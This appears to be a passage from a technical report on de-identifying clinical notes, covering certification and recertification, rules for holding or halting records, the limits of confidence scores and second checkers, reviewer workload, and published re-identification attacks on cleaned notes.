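An ordinary test set could not have guided this work. UCSF also ran each version on 18,000 notes that people had marked up, and the scores hardly changed from one version to the next. By the fourth round, there was about one leak per 18,000 notes, so a reviewer reading a sample of 776 would almost certainly have found none.

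But the search could find only what was in the databases. It might miss a misspelt surname, and it would not flag an identifying description such as "retired head of the village school". According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, ArcherHall's staff checked the search results instead of reading whole notes, so nobody was looking for such details. The final count of zero therefore means that no known identifier turned up, but the notes could still have contained some. ArcherHall's reviewer is also one of the study's authors.

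ArcherHall applied Safe Harbor to everything except dates, which UCSF shifts instead of removing. For the dates, ArcherHall used expert determination and estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients were at risk of identification.

Once a system is certified, the UCSF evidence supports not reading every note, but it does not support giving up samples. UCSF's archive grows by about two million notes a month, and the audits found leaks far too rare for readers to catch efficiently. But the certificate lasts two years, during which UCSF will add about 48 million notes. In that time the hospital may hire staff, open clinics and change its templates, and the original audit can't show how well the software handles those changes. Regular samples can reveal at least the more common failures.

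The certificate also covers only UCSF, one version of the software and about 150 types of note. Radhakrishnan's *Philter*, an award submission from UCSF, reports that the certificate took three years of development and repeated checks to obtain, and that the Irvine and Davis campuses are adopting the software. Those campuses can't rely on UCSF's certificate. When Moore and colleagues tested the older, open-source Philter, it found between 48% and 90% of names, depending on the collection.

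US rules do not require a certificate to expire. According to the HHS guidance quoted in HealthBlawg's *OCR Releases HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance on De-Identifying PHI* (2012), data may still be adequately de-identified when a time limit runs out. The law firm Foley notes in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* that the same guidance doesn't address data already released under a method that later fails re-evaluation. A hospital can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with recipients beforehand on what they will do if a renewal fails.

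### Changes that should reopen approval

A system should be recertified when something important changes, even if its renewal date has not arrived. At UCSF, any change to the algorithm or any new source of text requires another certification. The evidence supports a similar rule elsewhere.

| Change | Evidence that it matters | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| New template or format | Changing how names were written cost the Antwerp model up to 19.2 points of recall | Test notes in the new format |
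| New hospital or clinic | The same model fell from 98.9% to 87.0% outside its own hospital | Collect local names and mark up new notes |
| New type of note | TiDE's recall differed by about 20 points between two specialties | Mark up a separate test set |
| New model or instructions | Instructions that helped Sonnet cost MiniMax 14 points | Repeat the whole test |

Hellemans and colleagues obtained the Antwerp result on templates by altering one feature of the test notes at a time. Replacing the names with different ones made no significant difference, but changing the format of the names did. The largest loss was on invented notes, and the model trained on varied formats never lost more than 4.6 points. So a hospital does not need to retest whenever new patients arrive, but it should retest when a new form prints surnames first.

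Model updates are harder to notice because a cloud provider can change a model without changing its name, as Palacios and colleagues warn. They used a cloud service, so they limit their results to the models as served between 30 May and 28 June 2026. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can prevent such changes by fixing the exact version, as Burkin did. A hospital that uses a cloud service should repeat its test on a schedule, and a short self-test each time the system starts may catch sudden changes sooner.

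Repeating a test takes little time once people have marked the notes. The Antwerp model processed 300 notes in 18 seconds on a graphics processor and in just over five minutes without one. People need to look only at the results that changed, but they should add new notes from time to time so that developers do not tune the software to the old ones.

If UCSF's strict rule requires a full outside audit before staff can add "Millbrook" to a list of places, they may put off the correction and go on releasing the name. A sensible compromise would let them add local names after repeating the hospital's own test, and reserve the full audit for a new model, site or type of note.

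## When the system should hold a record and call a person

Once a tested system is in service, nobody will read most of its output. The software can flag notes for a person to check, but this is more efficient than drawing notes at random only if the software can detect the notes in which it has failed. It usually can't when it has missed a name entirely. Faults that leave a trace, such as a scan it can't process or a detector that crashed, are much easier to act on.

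### Flag, hold, escalate or halt

The software can respond to a suspected problem in four ways, with different consequences for Margaret Hale's note:

- To flag a note is to attach a warning to it. The software might warn that Hale's note still contains something like a phone number, but the note goes out on schedule unless someone acts on the warning.
- To hold a note is to keep it back until someone clears it. The software might do this because the second page of a scanned letter is too faint to read.
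- To escalate is to send the problem to a named person for a decision. A reviewer who can't tell whether Hale's old job identifies her might pass the note to the hospital's privacy officer.
- To halt is to stop the run, so that no notes go out at all. The software should do this if the model that finds names fails to load.

A halt ends one run. A person should decide whether to suspend the whole system or cut off access to notes that researchers already have, because those are larger decisions.

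If the system flags a note without holding it, the note may reach its recipients before anyone reads the warning. The calculations here therefore assume that the system holds every note it flags.

### The limit on flag-based review

Suppose the system flags a share f of the leaks, and reviewers remove a share h of the flagged leaks. Together they remove a share f × h of all leaks, so even perfect reviewers (h = 1) can't remove more than the share f.

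If a million notes contain 80,000 leaks, with f = 0.6 and h = 0.95, reviewers remove 57% of the leaks and 34,400 remain. The table compares this with a weak flag that catches a tenth of the leaks, and with the earlier example of one person reading every note.

| Notes reviewed | Share flagged (f) | Share of those caught (h) | Leaks removed | Leaks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes | 60% | 95% | 45,600 | 34,400 |
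| Flagged notes | 60% | 100% | 48,000 | 32,000 |
| Flagged notes | 10% | 95% | 7,600 | 72,400 |
| Flagged notes | 10% | 100% | 8,000 | 72,000 |
| Every note | – | 81% | 64,800 | 15,200 |

Reviewers of flagged notes should catch more than 81% of the leaks in those notes, because the flag shows them where to look. But even if they catch 95%, the flags would have to cover about 85% of all leaks to match one person reading every note. If the flags catch few leaks, training the reviewers will barely increase the total caught.

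A system that held every note would have f = 1, so a high f alone does not show that a flag is useful. Holding 10% of the notes at random would catch about 10% of the leaks, so a rule that holds 10% has to catch many more than that to be worth having. If the misses are independent, about 7.7% of the million notes contain a leak, so a rule is hardly better than chance if only 10% of the notes it holds contain one.

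Leaks can be easier to catch when they cluster in the same note. If each leak had an independent 60% chance of raising a flag, a note with four leaks would have a 97% chance of raising at least one, and a reviewer who read the whole note could find the others. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a rule that misses one mention of Millbrook will also miss later ones.

To estimate f, a hospital has to read some of the notes that the system did not hold. Suppose the system holds 100,000 of the million notes, and these contain 60% of the leaks. The other 900,000 notes contain 32,000 leaks, so a random sample of 500 notes would include about 18 of them. If reviewers read only the held notes, they will see many leaks and may conclude that the system works well.

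### A guard that flagged two leaks in 271

The only published measurement of f for a de-identification guard appears to be in *Morpheus*, released in October 2026. It evaluates software of the same name that de-identifies Greek clinical notes on a hospital computer before sending them to an outside language model, which extracts research data. The developers tested the software on 500 synthetic discharge summaries for heart and kidney departments, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two clinicians independently corrected the marked identifiers in every summary.

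The software removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, or 96.6%, and left 271 in 210 of the notes. A separate program, the "egress guard", then scanned the finished text for anything shaped like a phone number, address, postcode, email address or record number. The guard has a list of the surrogates that the software inserted, so it can ignore an invented phone number and flag a real one.

The guard flagged two of the 271 leaks, so f was 0.7%. Correcting both would have raised the share of identifiers removed from 96.59% to 96.61%. At that rate, reviewers who correct 95% of flagged leaks would remove about 560 of the 80,000 leaks in the million notes.

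Only seven of the 271 leaks were of a kind the guard scans for, so this result makes the guard look worse than it was. Of the rest, 199 concerned the hospital, and the guard does not look for hospital names. Another 55 were vague or partial dates, such as a month and year in the patient's history. No patient's own full name, phone number, record number or date of birth survived in any note. Three complete details linked to patients did survive: two relatives' phone numbers and the surname of someone accompanying a patient. The guard caught both phone numbers.

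| Leaks counted | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaks | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Linked to a patient, not just the hospital | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Of a kind the guard scans for | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Complete details linked to a patient | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The last row is the most favourable and arguably the most relevant to privacy, but it is based on three leaks. The third row is more useful to a developer because all five misses had fixable causes. Two postcodes stood alone between commas, but the guard's rule expected a label or a town beside them. Three street names followed a label that was missing from the guard's address rule. The guard shares that rule with the main software, so both missed the same addresses.

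In normal use, someone reviews every note that the guard flags, but the study did not measure this step, so there is no value of h for these reviewers. The developers therefore call 96.6% a floor, which is fair, but reviewers who corrected only what the guard pointed to could hardly have raised that figure.

### Why low confidence doesn't reveal a missed name

Holding every note in which the software has low confidence won't reliably catch the identifiers it missed, because many programs score only the items they mark. In Hale's note, a program might give "Margaret Hale" 0.97 and "Parkinson" 0.55. A rule that held notes with any score below 0.6 would send this one to a reviewer because of "Parkinson", which is an over-redaction. "Millbrook" has no score because the program didn't mark it, so a reviewer checking "Parkinson" would notice it only by chance.

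*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) tested the scores from GLiNER, the family of models that the Greek software uses to find names and places. It used news, social media posts and long web articles, but no clinical notes. Correct marks usually scored higher than wrong ones, but the scores overstated accuracy by 24 to 47 percentage points on average. Discarding low-scoring marks improved the balance of precision and recall. This makes sense when compiling a list of names, but in de-identification it would leave the doubtful words in the note.

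Chaganti also sent the documents with the lowest average scores to a larger model and compared the results with sending documents chosen at random. When half the documents were sent, choosing by score had a small advantage on the long articles and no clear advantage on the other two collections. The scores were also unrelated to how many of a document's names were new to the model. If the same holds for clinical notes, low scores would not identify a clinic whose villages are missing from the software's list of places.

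Some programs score every word, including those they leave in. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects. The model removes a word unless its score for not being a name is above 0.9. Even with this cautious setting, it left in 24 of the 179 name words in the test reports, so it must have scored at least part of each one above 0.9 for not being a name. *DeformAr* (2025) describes a similar problem in Arabic, where a name-finding model was especially overconfident when it mistook names for ordinary words.

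The 24 missed words were in 13 of the 71 reports that contained names. In eight of those 13, the model had marked no names correctly, so no correct mark could draw a reviewer's attention to the report. A specialist judged that one of the 13 reports could identify someone directly and two could when combined with other details. Most of the remaining leaks were harmless, such as a pair of initials.

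A more promising method is conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set thresholds that should keep errors below a chosen rate. For each word, the software returns "identifier", "not an identifier" or both, and it holds the note when the answer is unclear. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 15 tabular datasets, including fraud and medical records. An overall 90% guarantee sometimes covered fewer than 1% of the rare, costly cases, because the common cases were enough to meet the target.

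Identifiers are rare in the same way. The Yellow Card test reports contained 179 name words and more than 263,000 others, so a program that marked nothing would be right about 99.9% of the words. A hospital would therefore need a separate guarantee for identifiers, preferably one for each kind. In the tabular tests, separate guarantees raised coverage of rare cases by an average of 62 percentage points. But these guarantees hold only if new notes resemble the marked-up examples, so they could fail on notes from a new clinic.

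### A second checker needs different knowledge

If the software doesn't recognize Millbrook as a village, running it again won't help. A different program may not help either if it was trained on the same notes or uses the same list of places. To catch what the first program missed, the second needs information that the first lacked.

Adding a second method can help very little. Meldau and colleagues supplemented their model with rules that look for words after "Dr" or "name:", or before "M.D." The rules came from the i2b2 collection, which had also supplied much of the model's training data. The rules found only about two of the 24 name words that the model had missed, and added about 320 false marks. Used as a flag, they would have had an f of about 8%, with roughly 160 false alarms for each leak caught. Posada and colleagues also found that adding fixed patterns to a trained model changed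 overall recall by no more than 0.3 percentage points on either of two collections.

The combination that Burkin tested worked better. The language model missed 23 places in one set of nursing notes, and the model trained on clinical notes found 19 of them. Burkin attributes this to the clinical model's training data, in which people had marked hospitals as a separate category. But the combination also added many false marks, which lowered precision from 88% to 57%. A hospital could remove everything that either model marks, or hold for review only the notes in which the clinical model marks a place that the language model missed. Holding notes would preserve more clinical text but take more of the reviewers' time.

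Burkin's language model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers when it checked its own marks. When it could reject only the clinical model's marks, excluding those for places and organisations, it lost two of 844 identifiers and raised precision by 12 percentage points.

A language model from another company may still miss the same identifiers as the first. When Palacios and colleagues had several models vote on ten of the Texas notes, recall rose from 98.1% to 98.6% at six times the computing cost. The misses that their four leading models shared were mainly ambiguous partial dates and local names.

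Studies of other tasks support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their combined judgments were worth only two or three independent votes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models that graded other models tended to accept wrong answers that they would also have given, especially when the grader and the graded model came from the same company. Holding notes on which two models disagree therefore misses the errors they share, such as both taking "Millbrook" for an ordinary word. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to detect.

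The patient's own database record is a better source of information that the detector lacks. *Clinical records anonymisation and text extraction (CRATE)* (Cardinal, 2017) describes open-source software that takes each patient's names, dates, addresses and numbers from the database and searches the notes for them. It looks for each date in many formats, including some with full stops. At the clinic with unusual dates, it could find Hale's birth date as "14.06.1958" even if the detector recognized only dates with slashes, and it could find "Millbrook" if the database held her address. But, as Cardinal acknowledges, it can remove only what the database contains.

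CRATE can also allow for spelling mistakes, so a search for "Jakob" finds "Jacob". This works best for long or unusual names. "Hale" is one letter away from both "male" and "have", so allowing even one mistake would remove ordinary words throughout her notes. Holding every note that contains a near match would hold nearly all of her notes. For a longer surname, a hospital could remove exact matches automatically and hold notes that contain a near match. A false match would then take a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss instead of damaging the text.

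Repeating the database search at the end is useful for catching identifiers that the software found but failed to replace. DeidSharp's leak guard can catch only these because it uses the same known details and patterns as the first search.

A checker can also miss details because they are missing from the list it works from. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that rewrites requests for medical, legal, banking or travel advice before sending them to an outside model. One step lists the sensitive details in the request, and after the rewriting, a local model tries to guess each detail on the list. The system sends the text only if the guesses mostly fail. The first step found 95% of the details in the synthetic test requests, so the checker never tested the other 5%. The test was also lenient because the local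 model was weak at guessing. On a separate set of original requests, it recovered 49% of the details, while a stronger model recovered 67%.

### Triggers that need no confidence score

Many failures leave evidence that software can check without estimating its own accuracy. The system should hold a record if the fault is in that record, but halt the run if the fault is in the system itself, because any note it has processed since its last successful test could be affected.

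| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Part of a scan is unreadable | Hold the record |
| The note's type, format or language was not in the hospital's test | Hold every such record |
| The model's output stops early | Retry in smaller pieces, then hold the record |
| A known patient name remains in the output | Hold the record, and halt if it happens repeatedly |
| A detector crashes or fails to load | Halt the run |
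| The start-up test fails | Halt the run |

**Unreadable scans.** Software has to turn a scanned letter into text before it can clean it, and an error at that stage can make a name such as "Hale" unrecognisable to every later check. The 96.6% for the Greek software doesn't cover this step, because the developers supplied the test notes as text. *OBIA* describes an open archive of medical images that already isolates problem images during de-identification, and its staff inspect images by eye as part of quality control.

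A list of approved note types is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the system then holds unfamiliar types by default. Nind, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *An extensible big data software architecture managing a research resource*, describe this arrangement for Scotland's national archive of medical scans. An image can go to researchers only if the team has an anonymisation protocol for that type of image, such as CT. A hospital could also keep lists of approved clinics, templates and languages. Language deserves its own check because, according to *Morpheus*, English-language models can miss Greek names and mistake ordinary Greek words for names.

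A hospital can't rely on false alarms to show that a model is processing unfamiliar notes. When Posada and colleagues moved their model from Stanford's notes to another institution's, its recall fell from 85% to 56% for phone numbers and from 90% to 64% for ID numbers. Overall precision fell only from 89% to 87%, so staff who checked only for wrongly removed words would have noticed little change.

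**Truncated output.** If a model that rewrites the whole note stops early, a length check can catch the short output. Palacios and colleagues counted any output less than half as long as the original as a failure. In live use the limit should be much stricter, since losing even a quarter of a note matters to researchers. Stopping early is more dangerous when the model returns only a list of identifiers, because the software removes those on the incomplete list and leaves every later one in a note of normal length. The software therefore has to check that the list ended properly.

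This is a common failure in small models. On web articles of about 4,000 characters, the smallest language model Chaganti tested failed to complete its list 27% of the time. Allowing more than three times as much output reduced the failure rate only to 25%. A larger model from the same family had no failures. DeidSharp splits the text in half and tries again, then stops without releasing anything if the answer still doesn't fit.

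**Known names in the output.** If a patient's known name, such as "Hale", survives in one note, that is a reason to hold that note. If known names survive in the notes of five patients out of 100, when the usual rate is one in 1,000, the replacement step has probably broken. The software should then halt instead of sending reviewers hundreds of notes with the same fault. The hospital has to run this check before the notes leave its secure system, because the checker needs the patient's real name. Nind and colleagues likewise let their de-identification analysts see identifying details, because an analyst has to know that a patient is called Jones to search the report for "Jones".

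**Failed start-up tests.** Each time the Greek software starts, it cleans a fixed synthetic note and compares the result with the output its developers approved. If the two differ, perhaps because a model is missing or a software package was updated, it holds every document. One note can reveal only large changes, and a test at the start can't detect a fault that develops later. For long runs, a hospital could repeat the test at the end and release the notes only if the software passes both times.

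The system could also hold any note in which the software marks far fewer identifiers than is normal for the note's type and length. The discharge summaries that Burkin used averaged 59 identifiers each, so software that finds none in such a summary has almost certainly failed. This check might catch a note in a format that the software can't handle, but it would not catch a single missed name.

None of these triggers would catch "retired head of the village school", because the system needs a different kind of test to decide whether to hold a note for what its details reveal together.

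### The cost of holding too much

Every held note needs a person, so holding notes whenever there is doubt may seem safe but adds to reviewers' work. Hu and colleagues' system held 250 of 400 requests. It released 57% of the legal requests but only 30% of the medical ones, probably because medical advice often depends on the same details that identify the patient, such as age and past operations. These were short requests, not hospital notes, but if a hospital held 70% of a million notes, reviewers who took 87.3 seconds over each would need more than nine person-years, compared with 13 to 14 for reading all of them.

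The system did much better on a second set of requests, in which fewer of the sensitive details mattered to the answer, and released 67.5% of them automatically. So the number of notes a hospital has to hold depends partly on what the recipients need, and the hospital may be able to hold fewer by removing details they will not use.

Singh and colleagues give a formula for when holding a record is worthwhile. The most a hospital should pay for each review is the expected cost of errors without holding minus the expected cost with holding, divided by the share of records held. The calculation must also include reviewers' own mistakes, which reduce the benefit.

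The cost calculation for leaks is simpler. At $50 an hour, reviewing one note costs about $1.21. If half the held notes contain a leak and reviewers catch 95% of those, each corrected note costs about $2.55. If only one held note in 20 contains a leak, the cost rises to about $25. That may still be worth paying to keep a patient's name private, but the hospital would do better to pick notes for review at random, at about $17 per corrected note.

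Queues can also make reviewing worse. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 notes a day and holds 5% of them. Reviewing 500 notes takes about 12 hours, which two people could manage. If a new template raises the share to 15%, the queue grows by 1,000 notes a day. To keep up, the same two people would have to cut their time on each note from 87 seconds to 29.

If reviewers hurry, h will probably fall. Suppose the extra holds raise f from 0.6 to 0.7, but the rush lowers h from 0.95 to 0.75. Reviewers would then remove 42,000 of the 80,000 leaks instead of 45,600, even though the system held three times as many notes. A hospital should therefore set a limit on the queue and investigate when the queue reaches it. A sudden increase in held notes usually has a common cause, and approving the new template after a proper test would clear more notes than reading faster. The system should never automatically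 release a held note because it has waited too long.

Dropping held notes from the data can bias the research, even though it is the easiest way to clear a queue. If a collection began with equal numbers of medical and legal requests, and Hu and colleagues' system dropped everything it held, medical requests would make up about a third of what remained.

An archive of clinical notes could lose particular patients in the same way. If the system holds all 20,000 notes from the clinic with unusual dates, dropping them would remove only 2% of the archive but could remove almost everyone from Hale's part of the county. A researcher studying falls among older people in villages would not know that these patients were missing. Holding every note in an unfamiliar language could also exclude patients who don't speak the main one.

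Releasing held notes late is better than leaving them out. If the hospital can't clear a note in time, it could remove the doubtful passage and release the rest, or release only the patient's structured data, such as test results and diagnosis codes. It should also tell researchers how many notes it held back, broken down by clinic, note type, language and age group, so they can judge whether the missing notes affect their results.

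## Records that identify a patient without naming anyone

A hospital could remove every identifier, clear every held note and still release a record that some readers would recognise. Suppose a physiotherapist's note about Margaret Hale looks like this after cleaning:

> NAME attended on DATE. Broke her hip when the stage collapsed as she opened the village fair. Parkinson's disease. Lives alone and walks with a frame.

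The software made no mistakes, because the only identifiers in the note were a name and a date. But anyone who was at the fair and reads the note will recognize the patient and learn that she has Parkinson's disease.

### What a reviewer can tell from one note

A careful reviewer would notice that the accident is unusual, but the risk also depends on whether a newspaper reported it, how many other people it could describe and whether any of the researchers live nearby, none of which the note shows. Ford and colleagues, in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give similar examples, such as a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

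In the experiment closest to the neighbour's case, Meystre, Shen and colleagues replaced the identifiers in 86 patients' discharge summaries with surrogates, then showed the summaries to 19 doctors who had recently worked in the department that treated the patients (*Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?*, 2014). At least two doctors read each summary. The doctors thought they recognised four of the patients, usually from a treatment, a diagnosis or a scan, but each time they gave the wrong name or couldn't give one.

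By the rule of three, doctors might still recognise up to 3.5% of such patients. Six of the 19 doctors had spent only two weeks in the department, so they may never have met the patients they were reading about. Meystre and colleagues say that larger studies, with more rare cases, would give a better estimate. The result is reassuring about ordinary admissions, but much less so about those caused by an event like a stage collapse. The doctors were wrong every time they felt they recognised a patient, which suggests that a reviewer's feeling of recognition is a poor test.

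### From one note to the whole record

Two notes can each be safe to release alone and still identify a patient together. Suppose a hospital serves 3,000 women in their late sixties. If one in 100 has Parkinson's disease, a note that gives only a patient's age group, sex and that diagnosis fits about 30 of them. If one in 300 is a retired head teacher, a note that gives only her age group, sex and former job fits about ten. A reviewer who requires at least ten possible patients per note would pass both. But if Parkinson's is no more common among retired head teachers than among the other women, the expected number with both is about 0.1, so a patient who has both is probably the only one.

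Recipients can combine the notes only if they can tell that both concern the same person. Consistent surrogates make this easy, because both notes call the patient "Joan Pryce". Posada and colleagues point out that choosing a new surrogate at every mention removes the link, but researchers who follow patients over time need it. A hospital could therefore keep the link only for projects that use it. Software is unlikely to detect the combination, since most open tools for clinical text process one note at a time.

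Some evidence suggests that whole records are easier to identify than single documents. Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, gave six people 60 French hospital documents chosen to be difficult for their software. Half the documents came in two batches of 15, each about a single patient. Searches on the web and in a reverse phone directory identified nobody. Two patients were identifiable, but only to someone who had several documents about the same patient and access to the hospital's information system. Ford and colleagues also cite a study of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that multiple records from one patient raise the risk of identification.

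A dataset's source can narrow the search further. If every record comes from one clinic's 40 Fabry disease patients, a reader who knows this has only 40 people to choose from, even when the note never mentions the disease. A reviewer who sees notes one at a time may not know where the dataset came from.

### Two attacks on cleaned notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how many patients a computer could identify from ordinary notes. They used Philter to de-identify 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained a small language model to predict six details from the de-identified text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer, and the year and month of the note. To simulate an attack, they found everyone in a patient database who matched the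 predictions and picked one at random.

At best, this identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test. That is about 37 times the 0.0091% success rate of guessing the most common values.

The attacker had a database of the complete patient population and, for training, de-identified notes already matched to the correct details. An outsider would rarely have either. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose more than 800,000 people across urban America, but this assumes the attacker has equivalent data on all of them.

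The attack was weak in other ways. The six details have only 5,760 possible combinations, and matching each record to a random patient with the same combination would be correct on average once per combination. If the database held all 170,283 patients, even perfect predictions would have identified at most 3.4% of them. The attack also made no direct use of rare events, which a neighbour would recognise.

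Removing the identifiers hid little about where patients lived. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 82.8 when it predicted the borough from the original notes, 78.4 from the cleaned notes and 58.6 from the diagnosis alone. Place names that Philter missed may have raised the score for the cleaned notes, but they can't explain why the model beat guessing when it had only the diagnosis. A reviewer can't solve this by deleting the diagnosis, because researchers need it.

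Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure in *DIRI*. They trained a model to match de-identified notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York, to profiles in a database of several thousand patients. After the best of three de-identification tools had removed everything it detected, the model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient.

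This attacker also started with more information. The profiles included record numbers, birth dates and addresses, so any of these that the tool missed could identify the patient. The 9% therefore probably includes patients identified through ordinary leaks as well as through quasi-identifiers. The team also selected notes that were easy to match. Their model matched only 5% when they used the first note on file for each patient. They raised this to about 90% on uncleaned notes by choosing notes with many profile details near the beginning and letting the model read more of each note.

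A stronger model with the same profiles would probably do better than 9%. The model tested was small by current standards and sometimes matched a note to the wrong patient even when the note still contained an address or record number.

### The case that the risk is very low

Both New York attacks need a list of patients to match against. Ford and colleagues argue that a secure data environment, where approved researchers work on the custodian's own system, can prevent this kind of matching. They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

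> risk = chance of a leak × chance that an attacker recognises it × chance that the attacker gets access

They base the first on the recall of the best software, which leaves 1–3% of identifiers in the text. They put the second close to zero, citing two studies of notes with surrogates. They also put the third near zero, because researchers must pass checks on their project, training and employer.

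The second estimate is too low. In one of the two studies, the ward experiment, Meystre and colleagues asked doctors whether they knew the patient but did not ask them to find leaks. In the experiment published in 2020, four readers did look for leaks among surrogates and found 26.8%.

A newer experiment gives a lower figure. In *GHMSCHRFT*, Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026) asked five people to search 100 Dutch medical reports for 21 leaks. Each person found zero to three, an average of 7.6%, and together they found five. Each also marked 24 to 55 harmless fragments, and none did significantly better than chance. This supports the view that surrogates hide leaks well, although there were only 21 leaks and the team had already excluded fragments it judged undetectable.

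The next table applies these figures to the 80,000 leaks in the million notes, assuming that the attacker already has access.

| Chance of recognising a leak | Source | Leaks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Ford and colleagues | Almost none |
| 7.6% | Average of five Dutch readers | 6,100 |
| 26.8% | Average of four readers in 2020 | 21,400 |

If access is nearly impossible, the probability of access multiplied by the probability of recognition is small whichever row is right, so the argument depends mostly on access. Access is a different kind of risk because someone who gets in may be able to read everything, whereas an attacker may recognise one leak and overlook the next. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of access and 26.8% recognition, the expected number of recognised leaks is about 21, but the actual number would be zero 999 times out of 1,000 and about 21,400 the other time.

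For Hale's physiotherapy note, the formula gives a risk of zero because there is no leak to recognise. Ford and colleagues discuss rare events separately and say that such events would identify only one person at a time. A secure environment can stop a researcher from importing a list of patients, but not from remembering the fair. The risk is smaller when software extracts the data and nobody reads the text. Ford and colleagues say this kind of extraction is often enough for clinical research.

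One review found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Only one involved data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it succeeded for 0.013% of records. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count may miss cases where someone recognises a neighbour in a record, since they have little reason to publish the fact.

### What better detection achieves

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reduced leaks by combining 13 detectors and replacing anything that any of them marked. On 400 German discharge letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person but altered about 13% of the words that were not identifiers. In a newsletter also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe". He advises improving recall rather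 than developing cleverer surrogates.

The advice about recall is well supported. In a collection of company e-mails, the team tried to identify the person behind each replaced name by comparing the words around it with those around known people in other messages. This attack succeeded for 72% of names in the original text and 0.9% after cleaning, or 3.9% after cleaning if the attacker could train on solved examples. When the team removed only what at least two detectors had marked, recall for people fell from 99% to 83%, and the untrained attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 5.1%.

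The evidence on the hospital letters is weaker. The trained attack identified 0.7% of people in the modified letters, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, but it identified only 2.7% in the unmodified ones. The team had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and more than half of these people appeared in only one document. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates are due more to the collection than to the protection. Their results also differ depending on whether surviving identifiers are counted by letter or by patient. At least one identifier that they meant to replace survived in 9.5% of letters, but 13.3% of patients had at least one.

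Another of their tests is closer to the village fair case. They gave a language model a text with one person marked and asked it to choose that person's name from a list of ten. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. With labels in place of the names, the model was right 34% of the time for public court judgments and 63% for a collection of news and other texts. They think it had memorized the published originals. On the unpublished hospital letters, it scored 12%. Using surrogates instead of labels lowered the scores, but an attacker who knows the method can turn surrogates back into labels. If a newspaper had covered the stage collapse, a model trained on the article might be able to supply Hale's name.

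A German test had a similar result to the test on the letters. The Medizininformatik-Initiative, a medical informatics programme, reports that a language model did no better than guessing when it tried to trace texts processed by the programme's surrogate tool.

### Estimating how many people a note could describe

A hospital could attack its own notes before releasing them. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a way to turn such an attack into a shortlist of possible patients for each document. It applies conformal prediction, the threshold-setting method described earlier, in four steps:

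1. The hospital chooses a pool of candidates, such as its patient register, and a program to act as the attacker. For each document, the program gives every candidate a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The hospital runs the program on a set of *n* documents whose patients it knows. Each document's score is the weight of the real patient plus the weights of everyone ranked above them.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate it will accept. With 99 documents and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th score.
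4. For a new document, it adds up the weights from the top and keeps each candidate for whom the running total does not exceed that threshold.

The shortlist should then include the real patient at least 95% of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the program gives Hale a weight of 0.60, followed by four women with 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The running totals are 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.93, so the shortlist has four names. If the hospital requires at least 11 names, it withholds the note or removes more detail. Huang and colleagues mention that Ontario's privacy commissioner has a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11.

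The guarantee holds only if the real patient is in the pool. In one test, a shortcut dropped the right person from the pool for 16% of documents, and the shortlist included that person only 84% of the time. New documents and the attacker must also resemble those used to set the threshold. When the team set the threshold for an attacker with ten known blog posts per author and tested it against an attacker with only one, coverage fell to 83.5%.

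The 95% is also an average over documents, so the errors could be concentrated among patients with unusual histories, as they were among the rare cases that Singh and colleagues tested. The guarantee also covers only the attacker that the hospital simulated. In one set of court judgments, an attacker with only basic facts about each case typically could not rule out any of the 1,268 candidates, while an attacker with keywords from each case could typically narrow them to one.

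A document with a long shortlist can still be unsafe. In a test on descriptions of fictional people, the median shortlist had about 170 names, but the attacker's first guess was right half the time. The length of a shortlist doesn't show how unevenly the weight is spread among the candidates. If Hale has a weight of 0.60, a higher threshold would add names to her list without making her any harder to pick out. The hospital should therefore also check how often the first guess is correct.

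A hospital should also choose the error rate before it sees the results. On court judgments with some quasi-identifiers removed, the median shortlist had 19 names at an error rate of 1%, four at 5% and one at 10%. A hospital that required at least 11 names could pass or withhold the same documents by changing the error rate.

Huang and colleagues did not test the method on clinical text. For now, it seems more useful for ranking records by risk than for approving them automatically.

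### A reviewer for the whole release

Someone who reviews the whole release before it goes out should decide what to do about Hale's note. This reviewer needs data on the population and knowledge of the recipient, which people reading single notes usually lack.

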